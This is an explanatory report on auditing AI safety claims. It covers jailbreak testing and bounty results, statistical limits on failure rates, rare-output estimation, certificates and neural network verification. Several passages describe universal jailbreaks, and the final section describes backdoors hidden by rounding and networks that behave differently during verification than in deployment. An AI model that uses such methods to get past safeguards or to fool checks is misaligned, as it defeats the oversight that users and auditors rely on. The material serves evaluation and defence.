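The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Finding one that bypassed safeguards against biological misuse took experts 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The testers used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

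This 40-fold increase is based on only two models, although increases like it are often a welcome sign of progress. The institute also found that the effort needed to break a model's defences varied widely between recent models from different companies, and between biological misuse and other topics on the same model. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and in data from a public attack contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure concerns a different topic, so it doesn't show whether the earlier trend continued.

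FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their tools and random search would spend about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted its attacks, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the likely cost of the same search above $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. The experienced tester's attacks on Grok were about 12 times as likely to work as random ones, so skill would lower the cost considerably. An attacker without FAR.AI's tools would first have to build some.

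Bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders for successful attacks, involve many more hours of testing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters that block questions about weapons. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then built a more usable version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. For the first five days, no participant got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the second test, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

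If that test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had broken the system. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts on the system's successor turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The company calls this the lowest rate of successful attacks it has measured for any of its defences. The successor may well be stronger, but its testers spent less than half as long on it as the public spent on the version that broke.

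Hours are also a poor measure for comparing tests. The results of seven hours' work by one specialist don't predict the results of 3,700 hours' work by 339 volunteers of mixed ability, or vice versa. Results depend on test conditions too. In the public demonstration, participants got instant feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was dangerous enough. A real attacker would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. Its continuing programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, tests whether the filters withstand attack and whether the company's monitoring detects vulnerabilities.

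People disagree about how much credit a defence deserves for making attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with a day of computation on ordinary hardware, so they gave their attackers large budgets. The UK institute sees value in delay, because if the strongest models are hard to misuse for a year or two, governments and companies have time to prepare before cheaper models have the same abilities.

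An insurer can nearly judge a defence by comparing what a forgery costs with what it earns. A forgery that takes €5,000 of work and earns €2,000 is not worth attempting once, but if the same method works on a hundred bills, or the fraudster sells it to others, the cost per bill falls to a small fraction of that. A universal jailbreak can also be reused and shared, and an attacker who wants a weapon may not care about profit. The effort needed to find the first successful attack is therefore useful for judging a defence only alongside an estimate of how quickly the defender would notice and fix the weakness.

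### The record a test should leave

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate belongs to one session and may not be reproducible in an audit. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, and developers change them without notice. An outsider who can't repeat the test exactly needs a record detailed enough to judge it. FAR.AI's is one of the more complete public examples:

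| Item | What FAR.AI recorded | What the insurer's tester would record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven models by version and settings, five domains, two test weeks | Model version, approval threshold, types of bill |
| Attacker | Access through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces; fixed attacks; one experienced tester for 500 of them | Whether the forgers knew the filter and had medical billing experience |
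| Budget | 1,500 attacks per model, with weak ones dropped after a first round | Number of bills, weeks of work, fees |
| Attempts | Totals for every model, including those with no successes | Every forged bill, paid or not |
| Scoring rule | Success on at least 75% of 72 requests in a domain, judged by an automated grader | What counts as payment, and who decides |

If a report leaves out failed attacks, a reader can't tell whether five successful attacks came from ten attempts or ten thousand. A developer could also run the test six times and publish only the round with the fewest successful attacks.

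The scoring rule can determine whether a defence passes or fails. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences. A company might advertise that as 99.8% protection. The organisers counted the scenario as broken, which is sensible when a fraudster needs only one bill paid. An automated attacker can also exploit the scoring. Nasr and colleagues found theirs earning high scores with outputs that would have achieved nothing, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

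FAR.AI documented its test well enough to reveal a weakness in the result. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgements on 600 responses. The grader wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, the same jailbreak would score 67% and would not count. None of the 600 responses came from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking probably still holds, as Timm and colleagues argue, because the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is so wide, but the counts of zero are less certain.

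A complete public record would include the attacks and so help attackers. FAR.AI withheld the details that might enable misuse, gave the companies an unredacted report, and offers it on request to governments, developers and established security researchers.

### Narrow tests and tests for show

The term "red team" goes back to nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the practice lost much of its purpose when it was adopted in AI. Military and intelligence red teams questioned whether a plan made sense, often before anyone carried it out. AI companies mostly take a finished model and look for inputs that make it misbehave. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start when someone first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue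 until the system is retired. They also call red teaming "performative" when nobody tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones.

The insurer could easily make this mistake. Its team might spend a month forging hospital bills and never check whether a policyholder whose genuine bill is wrongly denied can reach a person. The team would produce a list of clever forgeries but miss the failure that hurts the most people. Because the field has no agreed scope or criteria for a red-team exercise, the insurer could still truthfully say that its model had been red-teamed.

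The objection is sound, but its remedy makes auditing harder. No scoring rule will settle whether the insurer should use AI to judge hospital bills at all. That is a question of validation, and an auditor can check only that the company answered it.

One proposed reform is to open the testing to the public. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, point out that in-house teams may know too much about what they are testing, tend to use the developer's own categories of harm, and often lack people who resemble the users. They describe three exercises from 2024. The first, a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accepted any adult resident of the United States and enrolled 457 people. For the second, organisers chose a team from the pilot's 30 best scorers to test office software from four companies. The third, with Singapore's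 media regulator, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

These public exercises can find harms that a company's specialists would not think to look for, such as an insult that only speakers of one language would recognise. They are less suited to measuring resistance to serious attackers. Open contests attract many beginners, and the tasks in the American pilot included getting a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers invited the best scorers back, which is a sensible way to get both breadth and skill.

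The other main proposal is standardisation. Companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, so buyers learn little about how they compare with a competitor's. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard, a set of common attacks that every frontier model should withstand because some companies' models already do. FAR.AI treats failure as proof of inadequate protection but makes no claim about models that pass. This is the right approach for a fixed test, since a developer could train a model to resist the listed attacks and leave it vulnerable to all others.

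FAR.AI reduces this risk by drawing its random attacks from more than 100 million possible combinations, so no developer can prepare for each one, but all of them use the same 67 building blocks. A stronger standard would fix the threat model, the budget and the scoring rule, and let skilled testers choose and revise their attacks. Scores would then vary with the testers' ability, so two systems would be comparable only if the same testers, or testers of similar skill, had attacked both.

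## From test results to limits on failure rates

The insurer says its model denies fewer than 1% of valid claims. Adversarial testing can't check this because it doesn't measure how often the model fails. An auditor needs to take a random sample of valid claims from the insurer's ordinary work, count the wrongful denials, and use that count to calculate an upper limit on the denial rate for all valid claims.

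### No failures in n tests

Suppose the auditor picks n valid files at random and the model approves them all. If the model wrongly denies a fraction p of valid requests, it has a 1 − p chance of getting any one file right and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting all n right. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper limit:

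(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
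| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

Supporting the insurer's claim takes only 299 clean files. Supporting a failure rate limit of one in a million takes about three million, and an insurer that receives 100,000 valid requests a year would need 30 years to collect that many.

The 95% means that an auditor who always sets limits this way will set one below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular model's failure rate is under the limit also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%. The limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate, since a model that never fails gets the same 0.3% limit as one that sometimes fails but happened to pass all 1,000 tests.

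A clean test record is weaker evidence against rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean record is strong evidence against that rate. At a true rate of one in 1,000, it would pass them all 59% of the time, and at one in 10,000, 95% of the time. For any failure rate below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds that a model fails at that rate rather than at half that rate. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other evidence.

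### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would:

Upper end: Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025

Lower end: Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. An auditor who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can ignore the lower limit and use 0.05 in the first equation. When k = 0, this equation becomes the formula for a clean record.

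If the auditor finds four wrongful denials in 1,000 valid files, the upper limit is 0.91%, which supports the insurer's claim. A fifth raises the limit to 1.05%, which is too high to support it, even though the model wrongly denied only 0.5% of the sample. The auditor would need at least 16 wrongful denials to rule out a rate of 1% or less with the same confidence, so anything from five to 15 leaves the question open.

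Testing the equal-treatment claim takes far more data. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 tests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate is 1% and the other's is 0.5%. If older policyholders make a tenth of valid requests, a simple random sample would have to contain about 37,000 files. The auditor could use a smaller sample by picking more files from the older group.

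All of this requires exact counts. In nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with both its numerator and denominator. In that report, on Claude 2, Anthropic counted four prompts out of 328 that drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted only prompts, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

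### What the limit assumes

These limits hold only if the auditor drew the tests from the conditions of use, the tests were independent and correctly scored, and the system hasn't changed since. Each of these assumptions could easily fail at the insurer.

The auditor's past files may date from before a hospital chain redesigned its bills, and they leave out the handwritten requests that clerks reject themselves. If all the failures involve a kind of file that almost never appears in the sample, a perfect score on the sample puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

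Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

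Files are not independent if they share a cause of failure. A model that misreads one bill from a hospital will probably misread the next. If files come in clusters of m with correlation ρ within a cluster, n files provide roughly as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 clean files include 25 from each of 40 hospitals, with a correlation of 0.1. They then provide about as much evidence as 294 independent files. The upper limit rises from 0.3% to just over 1%, so the files no longer support the insurer's claim. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clusters.

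Scoring errors raise the limit too. Adjusters who see the model's verdict before giving their own may agree with it too readily. If they overlook half of the wrongful denials at random, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean files is 0.6% rather than 0.3%. But if they misread foreign bills in the same way as the model, they will miss the resulting wrongful denials however many files they review.

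The limit also applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the insurer retrains its model every month, an auditor who uses each month's 8,000 or so valid files can't get a limit below about 0.04% for any version. And if engineers have already tuned the model on the test files, its results on those files are weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

### Attackers and repeated attempts

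Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 forged bills from past investigations through the fraud filter and it catches them all. The 0.3% limit applies to similar forgeries chosen at random. A fraudster who finds one layout that the filter misses will keep using it and may succeed every time. A failure rate is an average over inputs, and someone who chooses the inputs can avoid those the system handles well. Ruling out failure on every input in a set requires a formal proof.

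Attack attempts can't simply replace random tests in the formula. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last has run one trial. How much a failed campaign lowers the odds that a system is unsafe depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against unsafe systems and against acceptable ones. If it would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure divides those odds by nine. If it would break 85% of acceptable ones instead, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. To estimate the 90%, a tester has to run the campaign against a system known to have the weakness. Kaur reports that AI laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish the result.

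Attackers can also keep trying, and their chances then depend on how much each failure sets them back. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task that has several stages. Testers start the agent at each stage, because complete successes would be too rare to observe. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At the 97.5% confidence level, its success rate could still be almost 9% at every stage.

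If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The test results then put its chance of finishing below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, that limit holds for only ten attempts. A fraudster who has to take out a new policy after every rejected bill starts over each time, while one who can keep using a registered fake clinic is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the tests can't confirm.

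### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate small failure rates without millions of tests. The oldest is importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more common in the sample and then adjusts the estimate to correct for this. Suppose one valid file in 1,000 is handwritten, and the auditor makes handwritten files half of a sample of 1,000. Handwritten files are now 500 times as common as in ordinary work, so each failure among them counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the model wrongly denies 50 of the 500 handwritten files and none of the others, those 50 failures count as 0.1 failures in 1,000 files, for an estimated rate of one in 10,000.

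But the estimate includes only the failures the tester found. Finding no failures in 500 files of other kinds is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimate. Importance sampling works well when the tester already knows where the failures are.

Angell and colleagues applied the method to the randomness in language models' answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful. To avoid sampling so many, they made a less safe version of each model by altering its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling and generally matched its results.

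That comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method's much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. The method also needs the model's weights and an automated judge of harm, whose mistakes affect the estimate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. They measure how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. Among the riskiest queries, −ln(−ln p), where p is that probability, tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of how rare queries that risky are. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, they can fit a line to the ten riskiest and extend it to predict the probability for the worst query in 100,000.

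The team, mostly from Anthropic, tested the method on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. In a smaller test with complete sampled answers, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases. The new queries always came from the same source as the old ones. Jones and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who adapt, or on deployments more than about 1,000 times larger than the test.

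Both methods depend on finding inputs or answers that are at least somewhat dangerous. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a model's internals could be used to estimate the probability of an output that no search had found. Using three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, they tested methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice to come next. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

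Wu and Hilton's main internal method splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than two forms of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in the approach, because searching for a failure can be practically impossible even when its probability is easy to estimate. Before scoring the methods, they adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor couldn't do.

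Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, the importance-sampling methods often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, much as nine successive one-in-ten chances make one in a billion. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and the recombination method scored best on a measure that heavily penalised underestimates. In a safety audit, an overestimate is usually the less harmful mistake, because an estimate of zero could get a dangerous system approved. All of these results concern single tokens from very small models, which is very different from auditing the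 insurer's model.

### Certificates for language models

A certificate gives guaranteed limits instead of an estimate. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such limits for the probability that a language model's answer to one fixed prompt has a stated property, such as not being toxic. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. BEAVER explores the most likely branches first and checks each complete answer with an automated judge. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 10%, the remaining 20% is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable answer must be between 70% and 90%.

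Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts per task, which combined difficult requests with system prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of an acceptable answer and risky if it had less. The results for toxicity were:

| Model | Average limits on the chance of a non-toxic answer | Safe | Risky | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
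| Qwen3-4B | 68–91% | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57–79% | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3–32% | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–39% | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–24% | 1 | 279 | 20 |

The limits are 21 to 39 percentage points apart on average, for answers of at most 32 tokens, and each prompt took about two minutes. That gap is narrow enough to show that a model is often toxic, but far too wide to confirm a failure rate under 1%. Longer answers make the tree grow very quickly, so the limits would be almost useless if the insurer's model wrote a page of reasoning before its decision. If it replied with only "approve" or "deny", an auditor who could see its probabilities could read off the exact chance of a wrongful denial for each file.

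To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around the share certified as risky. With 95% confidence, at least 14% of prompts of this kind are risky for Qwen3-4B, and at least 83% for each of the last three models in the table. These figures are minimums because undecided prompts count as not risky. To get a maximum, an auditor would have to count them as risky, which would raise the number of risky prompts for Qwen3-4B from 54 to 158. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a related method that sets only a minimum on the probability of harmful output. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this method can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but never that it is safe.

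Other certificates cover whole conversations. C3LLM (Wang et al., 2025) bounds the chance that a model gives a catastrophically harmful response during a randomly generated conversation. *Lumos* (2025) restates C3LLM's specification as a short program that draws three queries, gives them to the model in turn and requires every response to be safe. Because these certificates rely on sampling, their bounds tighten as more conversations are tested. Fifty conversations without a harmful response would still allow a rate of 5.8%. The certificates cover only conversations that the program could generate.

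Multiplying guarantees for single responses gives a much weaker one for a long conversation. If each response is at least 99% likely to be safe, multiplying guarantees only about a 61% chance that 50 in a row are all safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets tighter limits by grouping similar stages of a conversation and modelling how the safety margin changes from turn to turn.

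Attackers can write prompts that no test sample contains. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) addresses this by limiting the probability of a given off-topic response, whatever the prompt. The insurer could use this method to guarantee that its model will almost never produce a particular piece of medical advice, however a fraudster words the file. But in practice the certificate covers a finite list of unwanted responses, so the model could still give bad advice in words that aren't on the list.

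## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

To rule out even one forgery that always gets through, the insurer needs a formal proof about every input in a set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the claim, for a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S:

For every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

The set X is often a small region around one known input, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount at each pixel. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof. It is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input for which the claim is false.

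### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2 + 0.5

ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The claim is that the output y is always above 0. Testing can't prove this because there are infinitely many inputs.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes lower and upper bounds at each step. Since x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so does h1. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h2 lies between 0 and 1. These ranges give y a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. The range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

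The claim may still be true. Interval arithmetic paired the smallest h1 with the largest h2, but h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 0 too. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" by considering combinations that never occur, although they often work well in practice.

Splitting the problem on the sign of x1 − x2 removes the mistake:

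- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

Every input in the stated set falls into one of the two cases, so y is never below 0.5 and the claim is true. The claim can fail outside that set. For example, y is −0.1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.3.

### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

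Only h2 needed a split, because x1 + x2 is never negative in this set. In a larger network, each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of possible cases, so k of them can give 2^k cases. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test for verifiers, advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only 300 ReLUs, but 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

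Linear bound propagation reduces the number of splits by carrying formulas through the network instead of bare ranges. It encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x1 − x2) never rises above the line that runs from 0, where x1 − x2 is −1, to 1, where x1 − x2 is 1:

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2 + 0.5 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 ≥ 0

The lower limit on y has risen from −0.5 to 0 because the formulas account for h1 and h2 depending on the same inputs. This would prove that y is above −0.1 without any split, but it falls just short of proving that y is above 0, so a verifier would still have to split on h2 for that.

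Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole input set. If the bound doesn't prove the claim, the verifier splits one ReLU into its two cases and calculates a tighter bound for each. It discards every case whose bound proves the claim and splits the rest again. Discarding a case early also discards all the smaller cases inside it, so a good verifier may examine only a few thousand of an astronomical number of cases. In the worst case, it still has to examine nearly all of them.

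The leading verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, is named after two refinements. The alpha part adjusts the slopes of the straight lines, because several lines can lie below the same ReLU and some give tighter bounds than others. The beta part uses every split made so far when computing bounds for the whole network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later addition that removes the parts of a case that the bounds have already settled. This more than halved the total running time on one type of control problem.

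These methods have made claims about ACAS Xu much faster to check. The first attempts to check its 186 standard claims took from seconds to days per claim, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per claim, finding 139 true and 47 false.

The number of splits also depends on how the network is written. The program ReluSplitter creates harder tests for verifiers by rewriting a network so that it has more undecided ReLUs but computes the same function. A developer who wanted to avoid verification could rewrite a network in the same way.

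### The 2026 competition

An annual competition has compared verifiers on shared networks, claims and hardware since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools from 11 teams, up from seven ranked tools the year before. The main track had 3,373 claims about 467 networks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and none if it ran out of time, and it lost 150 points for each wrong answer.

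The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 claims, or 94%. It proved 1,982 and refuted 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varied:

| Task | Largest network (parameters) | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
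| Classifying tiny images with transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Generating road images | 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure is a poor guide to how a verifier would do on a new network. Almost a third of the claims came from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are among the smallest. Without that benchmark, the winner's share falls to 91%. The competitors also proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which would count in the main track.

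A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The 18 claims about VGGNet16 covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 15 of them in under half a minute each. The other three took about 18 minutes each. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. The two transformers in the competition had two or three layers and were nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet 77 claims about them remained unsettled. The benchmark excluded claims that simple bound propagation could already prove, which made the set harder.

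Most of these claims concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the output. A robust network can still be inaccurate. The two transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. One network trained this way classified 84% of test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved that 66% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

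The competition also introduced a new specification language. Unlike the old one, it can express claims that compare two runs of the same network. The insurer's claim that age alone never changes a decision is one example, because it compares the decisions on one file with two different ages. An auditor can now at least write that claim in a form that standard tools read.

### How far this is from a language model

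VGGNet16 is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish how large those models are.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a verifier to test whether GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model change slightly. The method certified 20 of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, which is far too small a change to turn one word into another.

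Even this result is not quite a proof, because the method relies on error estimates multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of its certificates were wrong in tests. With a factor of 2, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no errors. Those checks used only 150 different samples, however, so the error rate could still be about 2%.

Stating which inputs the proof should cover is harder. An auditor might want a claim about every prompt up to a certain length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access would, in the worst case, have to try them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts. A white-box verifier can handle many inputs at once, as in the two cases of the worked example, but the set of inputs needs some structure, such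 as a range or a grammar.

The sentence benchmark in the competition shows one way to provide that structure. Its makers reworded each sentence many times and used a language model to convert every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions and tested whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly. In 61% of the boxes, the network misclassified at least one point. A proof for one of the other boxes covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers. The box may also leave out rewordings that nobody thought of, and it contains many points that no sentence would produce.

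An insurer could use the same approach, with the same gaps, for a filter that checks the text of hospital bills. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" are even more ambitious because they need a precise specification of real-world harm.

### Errors in verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a mistake in it can produce a false proof. Rounding is one source of mistakes, because most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding loses the 1. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

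Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that floating-point errors can make a property proved for an idealized network fail in the network that actually runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they took ordinary trained image classifiers and a complete verifier. They adjusted images until the verifier only just declared them robust, then searched near those images and found inputs that the running network misclassified.

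In the same year, Zombori and colleagues went further in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, building networks in which rounding hid a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes the network's behaviour. A leading complete verifier missed the backdoor. Adding tiny random changes to the weights exposed this trick, but the researchers expected that others would work.

A verifier can guard against rounding in its own calculations and still be wrong about a deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued this in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that use rounding errors to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them, and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave one way during verification and another in deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

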